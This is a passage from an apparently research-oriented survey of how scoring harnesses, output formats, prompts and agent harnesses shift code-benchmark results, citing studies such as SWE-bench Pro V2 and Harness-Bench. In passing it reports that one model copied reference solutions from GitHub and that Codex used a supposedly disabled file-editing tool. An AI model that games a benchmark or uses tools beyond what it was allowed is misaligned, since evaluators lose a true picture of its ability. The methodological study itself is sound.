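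A wrong chat template affects the reply itself, so a better extraction rule can't fix the problem. Two warning signs are replies that begin by continuing the user's request and replies that contain role markers as ordinary text. The model may also keep writing until it reaches the token limit if the harness doesn't recognize the marker that ends the model's turn. The remedy is to print the exact string that reaches the model, compare it with the developer's template, and generate the replies again.

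### Sorting the failures

A single pass rate hides all these differences. A more useful log gives each failed reply one of six results:

| Result | Possible causes |
| --- | --- |
| No code found | A refusal, a question, or a layout that the extractor doesn't recognize |
| Reply reached the token limit | A limit that is too low, or a model that repeats itself |
| Syntax error | Leftover prose, badly escaped line breaks, or badly written code |
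| Crash before the first test | A leftover label, a missing import, or the wrong code block |
| Wrong output | Usually a programming error, but sometimes the wrong block added to the prompt |
| Time limit reached | A slow or endless program, or a limit that is too strict |

Some harnesses can't produce this breakdown. The one in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) runs the entire reply as code if it finds no code block, so prose without a program scores zero, the same as a bad program. A separate audit in the same study does distinguish invalid programs from those that fail the tests. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) checks the extracted code with Python's parser and records syntax failures separately. It then checks that the file can be imported, which would also catch a leftover language label.

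The next step is to run the saved replies through a second extractor, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate them again. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), 33.10% of one model's programs were valid code, compared with 99.60% for the base model. The usual extractor took the last code block in each reply. Accepting a reply if any of its blocks was valid raised the 33.10% only to 33.12%, so the choice of block was not the problem.

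Sorting the 36,051 invalid programs then showed that the model itself had written broken code. An extra closing bracket accounted for 98.6% of the invalid programs, and only one looked as if the token limit had cut it off.

Rescoring the same answers can also reverse a result. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested how well models repair faulty programs. One fine-tuned model at first scored lower than its base model because fine-tuning had taught it to write rows of backticks, which appeared in 78.7% of its HumanEval+ programs at one setting and in none of the base model's. With the backticks removed, the fine-tuned model repaired more programs than the base model, by 6.2 points at one setting and 2.6 at the other. The researchers justified removing the backticks by counting them and checking that the new rule deleted no code from the base model's programs. That is a sounder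 reason than a higher score, which might only mean that the rule favors one model.

In maths, a scorer can also misread an answer because of its notation. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) first scored competition problems with fixed rules, and asking for structured output such as JSON appeared to lower models' scores by 10.1 points on average. The rules had rejected answers such as "10%" where the solution was "10". When a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, the drop shrank to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original drop had come from the scoring.

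However, a second extractor can be too lenient. If it accepts a reply whenever any code block passes the tests, a model that writes three programs gets three attempts. Researchers should therefore use the same extraction rule for every prompt and choose it before they see how it affects the scores.

The last step is to read the discordant problems. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, the model lost 12 problems and gained 5, which leaves only 17 pairs of replies to read. If eight of the losses were extraction errors and all the gains were real, the corrected count would be four losses and five gains, and prompt B would no longer look worse. A sample of the problems that failed under both prompts is also worth reading, since an extractor can miss correct programs in both sets of replies.

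### Dream-7B under two harnesses

A large gap between two published scores for the same model may come from the harness. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of always writing from left to right. Before comparing their own models with four others, they checked their harness against 18 scores that the other models' developers had published. Half of the differences were smaller than about two points, and 16 of the 18 were no larger than five. These are the results for one of the models, Dream-7B, in percent:

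| Benchmark | Published by its developers | Under the new harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| MBPP (Python) | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 57.9 | 44.5 |

The HumanEval gap is 22 problems. Dream-7B's developers let the model generate 512 tokens, sampled the output, did not cut it at stop sequences and used a separate program to clean up the HumanEval code. Xue and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens and always filled in the position where the model was most confident. They didn't change these settings one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

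The close match on MBPP makes a general fault in running the model unlikely. The cleaning program is a plausible cause, because the developers used it on HumanEval, where the prompt, unlike the MBPP prompts, contained no solved examples to show the model what layout to use. Scoring the same saved replies with and without the program would test this explanation.

Dream-7B's developers converted it from Qwen2.5-7B, and the choice of score affects whether the conversion appears to have helped or hurt. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5% on HumanEval under the new harness. Comparing this with Dream-7B's 44.5% suggests that the conversion lowered the score by 11 points. Using Dream-7B's published 57.9% instead suggests a small gain, but that comparison mixes two harnesses.

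The other large gap may simply reflect different test sets. Dream-Coder-7B's developers reported a score of 75.9% on a version of MBPP with 378 problems, while the model scored 62.4% under the new harness, which used 500. A better extractor wouldn't make the two scores comparable.

Xue and colleagues also changed how MBPP marks the start and end of a program, replacing the standard harness's [BEGIN] and [DONE] with an ordinary Python code block. Scores rose for 12 of the 14 model versions they tested. The largest gain, from 23.2% to 29.4%, was for one of the smallest models, while the changes for the largest models ranged from −1.4 to +2.0 points. A code block may be easier for a small model to continue, or it may make the end of the program easier for the harness to find, but the scores don't show which effect caused the gains.

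### HumanEval in five forms

*PromptResponse*, published in August 2026, varies the format of the problem rather than the answer. In July 2025, Thureck and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 164 HumanEval problems in five versions and ran each version of each problem ten times, producing 8,200 replies. The "vanilla" version leaves the problems unchanged. The JSON, Markdown and YAML versions keep the original wording but sort it into labeled fields. For the "tuned" version, a small Mistral model rewrote the docstrings to make them clearer.

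| Form of the problem | Average pass rate | Problems solved in all ten runs | Problems failed in all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Tuned | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

Only the tuned version had a significantly lower pass rate. The researchers recommend trying JSON first, but its 1.5-point lead over the original could easily be due to chance. Their statistical test treated the five versions as separate sets of problems. A paired test would have been more sensitive, because each problem appears in every version.

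The ten runs help to explain the drop for the tuned version. GPT-4o failed about 30 of the tuned problems in every run, compared with 6 of the originals. When a model fails a problem every time, the failure is more likely to have a fixed cause, whereas a problem it passes in five runs out of ten probably depends on random sampling.

Thureck and colleagues suggest that the Mistral model's wording suited GPT-4o less well. A simpler explanation is that the rewriting removed or changed some requirements. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewritten prompts. An extraction problem seems less likely, since every version included the same instruction to return only the function and its imports, and the researchers cleaned every reply the same way. But they don't count syntax errors or crashes separately, so we can't rule it out from the published results.

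### Do strict output formats harm the work or only its reading?

The effect of strict formats on answers has been in dispute since 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that models became less accurate if they had to reason inside a format such as JSON. The company dottxt replied that the comparison between strict and free output was unfair, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Constrained Decoding*. Newer experiments separate asking for a format in the prompt from enforcing it while the model writes, two things the early debate often mixed.

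Software can enforce an output format through *constrained decoding*. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of opening with the bracket that JSON requires and a 30% chance of opening with prose. If its chance of producing the correct answer in valid JSON was 42%, blocking the prose opening raises it to 0.42/0.70, or 60%.

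Nguyen and colleagues prove the general version. Let Z be the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. Enforcing the format divides the correct answer's probability by the product of the Z values at every step of that answer. No Z is greater than 1, so enforcement can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the prompt and earlier reasoning stay the same and that the format allows the correct answer. It also treats an answer as wrong if the harness can't read it.

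Their tests on eleven open models agree with the proof. On maths and word puzzles, enforcement matched or beat free output when the prompt stayed the same. The most consistent gains came from rules that also excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters when a puzzle had four words.

Lee and colleagues seem to disagree. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Much of the disagreement about enforcement may come from scoring, because they gave credit for a correct answer even if its format was broken. Enforcement raised the share of replies in valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, an improvement that didn't count toward their scores but would have in a harness that accepted only valid replies.

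Such lenient scoring makes it less likely that the 3.9-point loss from asking was a failure to read the answers. Letting the models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found that performance in maths recovered when models could reason before filling in the format. These results support a version of the original claim: some models do worse work when they have to reason and format at the same time.

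Newer closed models had less trouble. When Lee and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano for a format, their scores fell very little on average and often rose. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, so no extractor could have found the right answer. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcing JSON helped weaker models produce structured data, but the first-attempt score of the much larger Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%.

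Unlike these studies, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested programs, using HumanEval and MBPP problems in TypeScript, which checks types before a program runs. The study's software enforced TypeScript's own rules instead of those of a wrapper such as JSON. The type checker was incomplete and rejected some valid programs, including those that call a function before defining it.

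With this checker, Qwen2.5-32B's average score on HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 72.3% over ten runs at the lowest temperature. When the checker blocked a model's natural solution, the model had to produce unlikely code, which sometimes never ended. Qwen2.5-32B reached the token or time limit in 3.5% of the constrained runs and in none of the unconstrained runs, which explains part of the loss. A complete checker for syntax alone instead raised scores, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

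This fits Nguyen and colleagues' condition that the rules must allow the correct answer, which for code means every correct program the model might write. Enforcing JSON around a program meets that condition more easily, because a JSON string can hold any code. But it wouldn't prevent the line-break error Jadhav and colleagues had to correct, since a string with one backslash too many is still valid JSON.

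## How much do prompts matter for coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository over many steps, using tools such as a shell and a file editor. Rewording its prompt can greatly change what the agent does, but the share of tasks it solves usually changes by a few percentage points or by too little to detect, although OpenAI reported a much larger gain for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Changing the agent's whole harness, which includes the prompt, the tools and the software that runs the agent, often makes a bigger difference, but this doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

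### One prompt over many steps

In a single-reply benchmark, the model reads the prompt once and writes one program. An agent's harness calls the model repeatedly. Each time, the model replies with an action, such as a shell command, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation before the next call. Breunig points out in *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* that the system prompt is part of every call. It typically contains descriptions of the tools and instructions on when to plan, test and stop.

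*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 54 steps per task on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5.2 took about 12. Sonnet 4.5 therefore receives the same system prompt more than 16,000 times in one pass through the benchmark. A few words can change many of those steps. Agents ran `uv`, a tool that manages Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a repository's instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't.

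An agent can also recover from a bad start, unlike a model that replies only once. If the agent's first fix breaks something, it can run the tests, read the error and try again. Two prompts can therefore lead an agent to the same result through very different steps.

Breunig's post describes a small test from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked on some SWE-bench Pro tasks with the system prompt of either Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the Codex prompt, the model studied the code and documentation first and then wrote its solution once. With the Claude Code prompt, it tried something, looked at what broke and fixed it. Breunig concludes that the system prompt determines whether a model reaches its peak performance, but the test can't show that because every combination solved every task in the sample.

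### Wording, tools and the loop

Differences between two agents built on the same model can come from the wording of the prompt, the tools, or the loop around the model. The loop is the software that controls what the model receives next, what happens after a failed command, and when the run ends. For example, telling an agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it changes the wording, giving it a file editor as well as a shell changes the tools, and deleting old command output when the conversation gets long changes the loop.

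The categories overlap a little, because the model learns about its tools from text in the prompt. OpenAI's prompting guide *Using GPT-4.1* reports that passing tool descriptions through the API's dedicated field gave a 2% higher pass rate on SWE-bench Verified than pasting them into the system prompt.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) changed the tools but left the rest of the harness alone, in both Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Limiting the agents to running code significantly changed the cost of SWE-bench tasks in Codex (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹) but not in Claude Code (p = 0.12). The restriction was not complete, since Codex still used its supposedly disabled file-editing tool four times, compared with 344 times when the tool was available.

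### What developers report about their own prompts

OpenAI's guide recommends using the system prompt to remind any GPT-4.1 agent to keep going until it has solved the problem, to use its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call and reflect afterwards. OpenAI says these three reminders raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score "by close to 20%".

The guide doesn't give the score without the reminders, the number of runs, or whether the 20% gain is relative or in percentage points. It reports a best score of 55%. If that run included the reminders, the starting score was about 35% if the gain is in percentage points, or 46% if it is relative. Even the smaller gain, 9 points, would be about 46 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

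The first reminder may account for much of the improvement. A model trained for conversation tends to stop and report back to the user, but nobody answers in a benchmark, so the run ends with the bug unfixed. OpenAI similarly describes the model as changing from a "chatbot-like" state to a more eager agent. It separately credits explicit planning with a 4% gain. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so it can reason only in the text it writes between tool calls.

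These figures are poor guides to newer agents, which often reason by default and have had more training on long tasks. Anthropic later removed most of Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, which suggests that its 2026 models need fewer reminders.

Anthropic also found an instruction that lowered performance. On April 16, 2026, it added a brevity rule to Claude Code's system prompt to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The model was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus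 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the rule on April 20.

Removing one line at a time is the right way to measure what each line of a prompt does, but Anthropic reported the drop without naming the evaluation, saying how many others showed no drop, or giving a margin of error. It also says that the rule lowered performance in combination with other prompt changes, so the same rule might be harmless in a different prompt.

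Two other faults had affected Claude Code in the preceding weeks. From March 4 to April 7, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high. From March 26 to April 10, a bug in the loop kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so the agent no longer had a record of why it had made its edits. To users, all this looked like one broad decline. Someone comparing Claude Code's February and April scores could easily have attributed any change to the wrong cause.

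### Four instructions for a bug that no longer exists

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which shares much of its team with the AGENTS.md study, provides the clearest test of wording alone. It used 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and applied the correct fix before the agent started, so the bug report was out of date and the right response was to leave the program's code alone. Agents could still add tests or edit comments.

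The researchers kept each agent's model, tools and loop the same and varied only the instruction around the bug report:

- **Issue only:** the bug report with nothing added.
- **Edit:** a request to edit the codebase to address the task.
- **Reproduce:** an instruction to reproduce the issue first and then fix it.
- **Abstain or fix:** the same, plus a sentence telling the agent to report back and change nothing if the issue is no longer present.

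They also tested each instruction on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the bug still needed fixing. The table shows the percentage of already-fixed tasks where each agent correctly left the code alone and the percentage of ordinary tasks it solved.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, left fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6, solved ordinary task | GPT-5.4 mini, left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini, solved ordinary task |
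| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue only | 65.0 | 72.0 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Edit | 56.5 | 70.0 | 36.5 | 69.0 |
| Reproduce | 65.5 | 71.5 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5 | 72.5 | 88.5 | 65.5 |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the share of correct decisions to do nothing ranged from 36.5% to 88.5%. The gains from the last instruction over the bare report were significant for both models. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from lowest to highest added only about 4 points, within the margin of error.

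Permission to do nothing seems to have mattered more than the instruction to investigate. Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs with the "reproduce" instruction and 81.0% with "abstain or fix". But with "reproduce", it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs. In many of the others, it evidently recognized that there was nothing to fix but edited the code anyway.

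The ordinary scores moved much less. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the instructions didn't affect them, because each model's scores lie within one another's confidence intervals. Comparing intervals is a weak test when every instruction is tried on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 mini solved about 16 more tasks with "edit" than with the bare report. By McNemar's test, this difference would be significant unless about 67 or more of the 200 tasks changed result. The researchers don't report how many did, and this is the largest difference among several possible comparisons, so the gain may be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 solved four fewer tasks with the same sentence.

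This comparison is close to the missing experiment on task instructions for single functions, because it adds one request to an otherwise identical problem. But the agents had instructions even without that request, since the system prompts of Claude Code and Codex state that the model is there to work on code.

"Abstain or fix", the best instruction for outdated reports, also made the agents more likely to leave faulty code unchanged. In another test, the researchers gave the agents 150 tasks with an incorrect fix already in place, so every run required a change. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 made no change to the code in 70.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini made none in 77.3%. With "Abstain or fix", these shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

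Every task in SWE-bench needs a change to the code, so a prompt that pushes an agent to act can only help or have no effect. In its full prompt for GPT-4.1, OpenAI tells the model never to end its turn without having solved the problem and warns it that hidden tests exist. These instructions may suit a benchmark, but the results above suggest that they could be bad for a queue of bug reports that includes outdated ones. No one seems to have tested the prompt on such a queue.

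### Instruction files in repositories

Many repositories contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the agent's prompt. It may describe the code, give the commands for running tests and set style rules. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no such files, and a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories that have them. Each agent attempted each task once in each condition.

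Compared with having no file, files that the agents generated with the command recommended by the agents' developers lowered the share of solved tasks by an average of 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Files written by the repositories' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The p-value of 0.21 for the repository developers' files implies a plausible range of about −1 to +6 points, so these files may still have a modest benefit.

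Generated instruction files made runs 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on the new tasks. The agents followed the instructions, ran more tests and read more files, but didn't solve more tasks as a result. Most generated files contained an overview of the codebase, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini searched for and reread instruction files that were already in its prompt.

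Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no file, the whole file in the prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open when needed. He ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, three times per condition. These are the shares of runs that passed all the tests:

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
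| Whole file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences amount to a few runs and are not significant, but they are only weak evidence that the files don't matter. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks more times would help much less, because most were too easy or too hard for any file to make a difference.

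Khatri also read the runs that had narrowly failed and found that most failed because the agent lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. An instruction file doesn't normally contain that kind of design decision.

One warning did change how Claude Code worked. The file for a compiler called opshin says that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, the agent ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run, down from 3.67 without it, and the average run time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it while looking for explanations after the main analysis, so it needs repeating.

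*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an average near zero can also hide helpful and harmful files that cancel out. These studies also don't cover everything people want from the files. For example, a team may find a rule about naming or formatting well worth including even if no test checks it.

Tone had no significant effect on SWE-bench Verified in Deaconu and colleagues' tests, which were too noisy to rule one out.

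### GPT-OSS and the tools it expected

Changing the whole harness can produce much larger gaps in scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-OSS-120B scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but the same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, April 2026) investigates why the scores differ by 36 points.

In the leaderboard's logs, GPT-OSS-120B had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness didn't provide one. Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to use this tool in training. He then gave the smaller GPT-OSS-20B prompts with no tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. It tried to call tools for running commands, listing directories, searching, opening files and applying patches, so he built them.

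Mavrin also changed the message format. His harness works directly with Harmony, the format OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on, which puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. Most software converts Harmony messages to a more general format and back, which may distort them.

With both changes, GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort (OpenAI published 60.7%) and 53.3% at medium effort (OpenAI published 53.2%). Mavrin restarted high-effort runs that overflowed the model's context until they reached a final answer, so that score benefits from some extra attempts. He describes no such restarts at medium effort, where the match is just as close.

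This is good evidence that a harness with the right tools and format can reproduce OpenAI's scores for the small model. It doesn't explain the 36-point gap for the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which Mavrin didn't rerun. The small model has no leaderboard score, and he assumes it would score no higher than 26%. He calls the larger model's gap "the expected cost of harness mismatch".

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new tools from that of the new format, because no run changed only one of them. Testing four harnesses could separate the two effects: the original, one with only the new tools, one with only the new format, and one with both. Mavrin's loop differs too, since it retries malformed tool calls up to ten times.

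When Mavrin defined the tools in the developer message, as OpenAI's documentation advises, the model didn't call them reliably, but it did after he moved the definitions to the system message. On prompts about exploring a repository, the model then called the directory tool in 98.6% of replies, compared with 29.4% when the prompt defined no tools. He gives no figure for the developer message, so the effect of moving the definitions can't be calculated.

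### Claude Opus 4.5 under two harnesses

Another widely quoted gap comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer repository tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, a difference of about 69 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites these scores from a leaderboard published by the company Morph.

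Zhang and colleagues classify the switch as a change to the execution environment, the tools and the handling of context. Claude Code also has its own system prompt. The comparison can't show how many of the 9.5 points came from any one of these.

Internet access is another possible cause. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The loss of 114 tasks is larger than the whole gap for Opus 4.5. If one harness made copying easier, it could have scored higher even if the agent was no better at programming. Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, mostly because of faulty grading or requirements missing from the instructions, so neither of the old scores is a precise measure of ability.

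Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, with three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Moving from a minimal harness to a full one raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each and that of GLM-5.1 by 13. An intermediate harness with compressed context, shorter tool descriptions and automatic retries accounted for 3.5 to 7 points of the gain. The full harness added self-checks, validation and the ability to return to an earlier state. Each step changed several things at once, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of prompt wording either.

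Older results suggest that the advantage of an elaborate harness has shrunk. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models with their developers' harnesses and with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple open harness. Scores with the developer's harness were higher by 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The trend is only suggestive, because the scores come from different sources and higher scores leave less room for a gap.

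### Harness comparisons with late-2026 models

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of harnesses on recent models. It covers 300 work tasks in six categories, one of which is software engineering. It tested each of ten models in seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on the 274 tasks that don't involve images or other media. An agent earns partial credit for each part of a task it completes.

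For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score, for instance, ranged from 66.5 to 73.1. The Nanobot harness scored lowest with all three GPT-5.6 models, and without it their gaps shrink to about 3 points. Each combination of model and harness ran only once per task, so some of the remaining differences could be chance.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in a harness called Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Like GPT-OSS, Qwen called missing tools. It tried to read files with a tool that Goose doesn't provide, while other models used the shell. But Yao and colleagues found such calls on only 33 of 261 inspected tasks, so they can explain at most about a third of the gap. In other runs, Qwen worked out the key decisions and then kept reconsidering them without writing a plan or producing the files.

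In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanobot's loop shortened the conversation so aggressively that a notice replaced a tool's output before the model had seen it. A different system prompt would not have restored that output. Yao and colleagues let every harness keep its own prompts, tools and loop, which is the right choice for comparing products but doesn't show how much of the difference between harnesses is due to the prompt.

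The harness made less difference on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 remaining tasks. Mini-SWE-agent provides only a shell and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
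| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Only Inkling, the weakest of the three, showed a gap of more than 2 points. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in results, while most of the variation came from chance differences between runs of the same task. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

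A mismatch in software versions, not the agents' solutions, caused a few of the failures. Pi and OpenCode used a different version of Node, the software that runs JavaScript, than the grading program did. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node, and the grader then crashed on that component. These failures are the agent equivalent of extraction errors, and they can be identified only from the logs.

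A better prompt or harness can barely raise the strongest models' scores on this benchmark. Running in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). Where scores are lower, the harness's measured effect depends on the choice of tasks. In *Terminal Agents* (2026), the best and worst of three harnesses differed by up to 21.25 points on Claw-SWE-Bench Lite but by at most 7 points on SWE-bench Lite.

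In *SWE-sweep* (2026), the agent gets no bug report and has to find the bugs itself, so the benchmark is far from saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 1.6% of the bugs using Codex and 2.9% using mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.1% using Claude Code and 1.0% using mini-SWE-agent, so neither model gained much from its own developer's harness.

Adding information to the prompt had a far larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 19.2% when the prompt listed the lines that the correct fixes had changed, and to 75.3% when it instead included the original bug reports. Unlike general advice about planning or persistence, these additions change the task description and make the task easier, because they give the agent the location of the bugs or a description of what is wrong.

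## Can a change of prompt reverse a ranking of models?

A change of prompt can put a different model first. Most reported reversals involve models with scores so close that the benchmark couldn't separate them under either prompt, but a few are too large to be chance. The top model can also depend on whether models are ranked by their score on one prompt or by their average, worst or best score across several.

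### Two reversals in Java

Cheng and Mastropaolo tested their system prompts on several models, and the order of two of them depended on the prompt. In Java, with greedy decoding and no examples, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-32B swapped places between the shortest prompt and the one that adds the signature and exception rules.

| System prompt | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen-32B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
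| Baseline | 39.57% (91 problems) | 37.39% (86 problems) | GPT-OSS-20B, by 5 |
| + exceptions | 37.83% (87 problems) | 41.74% (96 problems) | Qwen-32B, by 9 |

Neither order of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-32B is established. McNemar's test can compare two models as well as two prompts, and the discordant problems are then those that only one of the models solved. A lead of five problems out of 230 can't be significant on the exact test. Even if GPT-OSS-20B had solved everything that Qwen-32B solved plus five more, the p-value would be 0.06. A lead of nine would be significant only if there were 17 or fewer discordant problems. The paper doesn't report that number, but Qwen-32B's own results differed on 20 problems between the baseline and the private-reasoning prompt, and the results of two unrelated models probably differ on more.

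The 14-problem shift in the gap has a little more support. If about 20 problems changed result for each model, the shift has a standard error of about 6 problems and is nominally significant. But four models and five prompts allow 60 such comparisons in Java alone, and this one stands out because the order flipped. Part of the shift also did not recur at temperature 1, where the exception rule raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by five problems instead of lowering it by four. Averaged over all five prompts at temperature 0, the two models are practically tied, at 40.0% and 39.7%.

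In the same study, changing the prompt reversed the ranking of Qwen-32B and the much smaller Qwen-1.5B. With the private-reasoning prompt and no examples, Qwen-32B solved 98 problems and Qwen-1.5B solved 62. With the baseline prompt and three fixed examples, Qwen-32B solved 16 and Qwen-1.5B solved 68. Both differences are statistically significant regardless of how many problems both models solved. Qwen-32B may still have been better at programming with both prompts if its low score came from misread replies.

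### Four scores and two winners

Suppose two invented models, X and Y, have these scores under three prompts, measured on enough problems to ignore chance:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 84% | 70% | 86% |
| Model Y | 82% | 81% | 83% |

A benchmark could summarize them in four ways, and each model wins twice.

| Score | Question it answers | Model X | Model Y |
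| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed (prompt 1) | Which model does better with this exact prompt? | **84%** | 82% |
| Average | Which does better with a typical prompt from this set? | 80% | **82%** |
| Worst case | Which does better when the prompt suits it badly? | 70% | **81%** |
| Tuned | Which does better with the prompt that suits it best? | **86%** | 83% |

Testing models with a single fixed prompt takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, and it is the right choice when the model will always run with that prompt. But the prompt may happen to suit one of the models better than the others.

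Averaging across prompts makes the result less dependent on any one wording. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend it to developers presenting a new general-purpose model. But the average still depends on which prompts are chosen. Without prompt 2, model X would win on average by 85.0% to 82.5%.

Worst-case scores matter for products whose users write their own prompts. The lowest score tends to fall as a benchmark adds prompts, so a low percentile is often more useful than the minimum. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests the 5th percentile for users who know little about prompting, the median for typical performance, and the 95th percentile for experts.

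Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that evaluators should optimize the prompt for each model before choosing between them, because companies rarely use a model with a prompt they haven't adapted to it. The result then depends on the tuning method and on how much effort goes into tuning each model's prompt.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products that need both a high best score and consistent results across prompts. It multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and average scores. Model X gets 0.86 × (1 − 0.06), or 0.81, and model Y gets 0.83 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.82.

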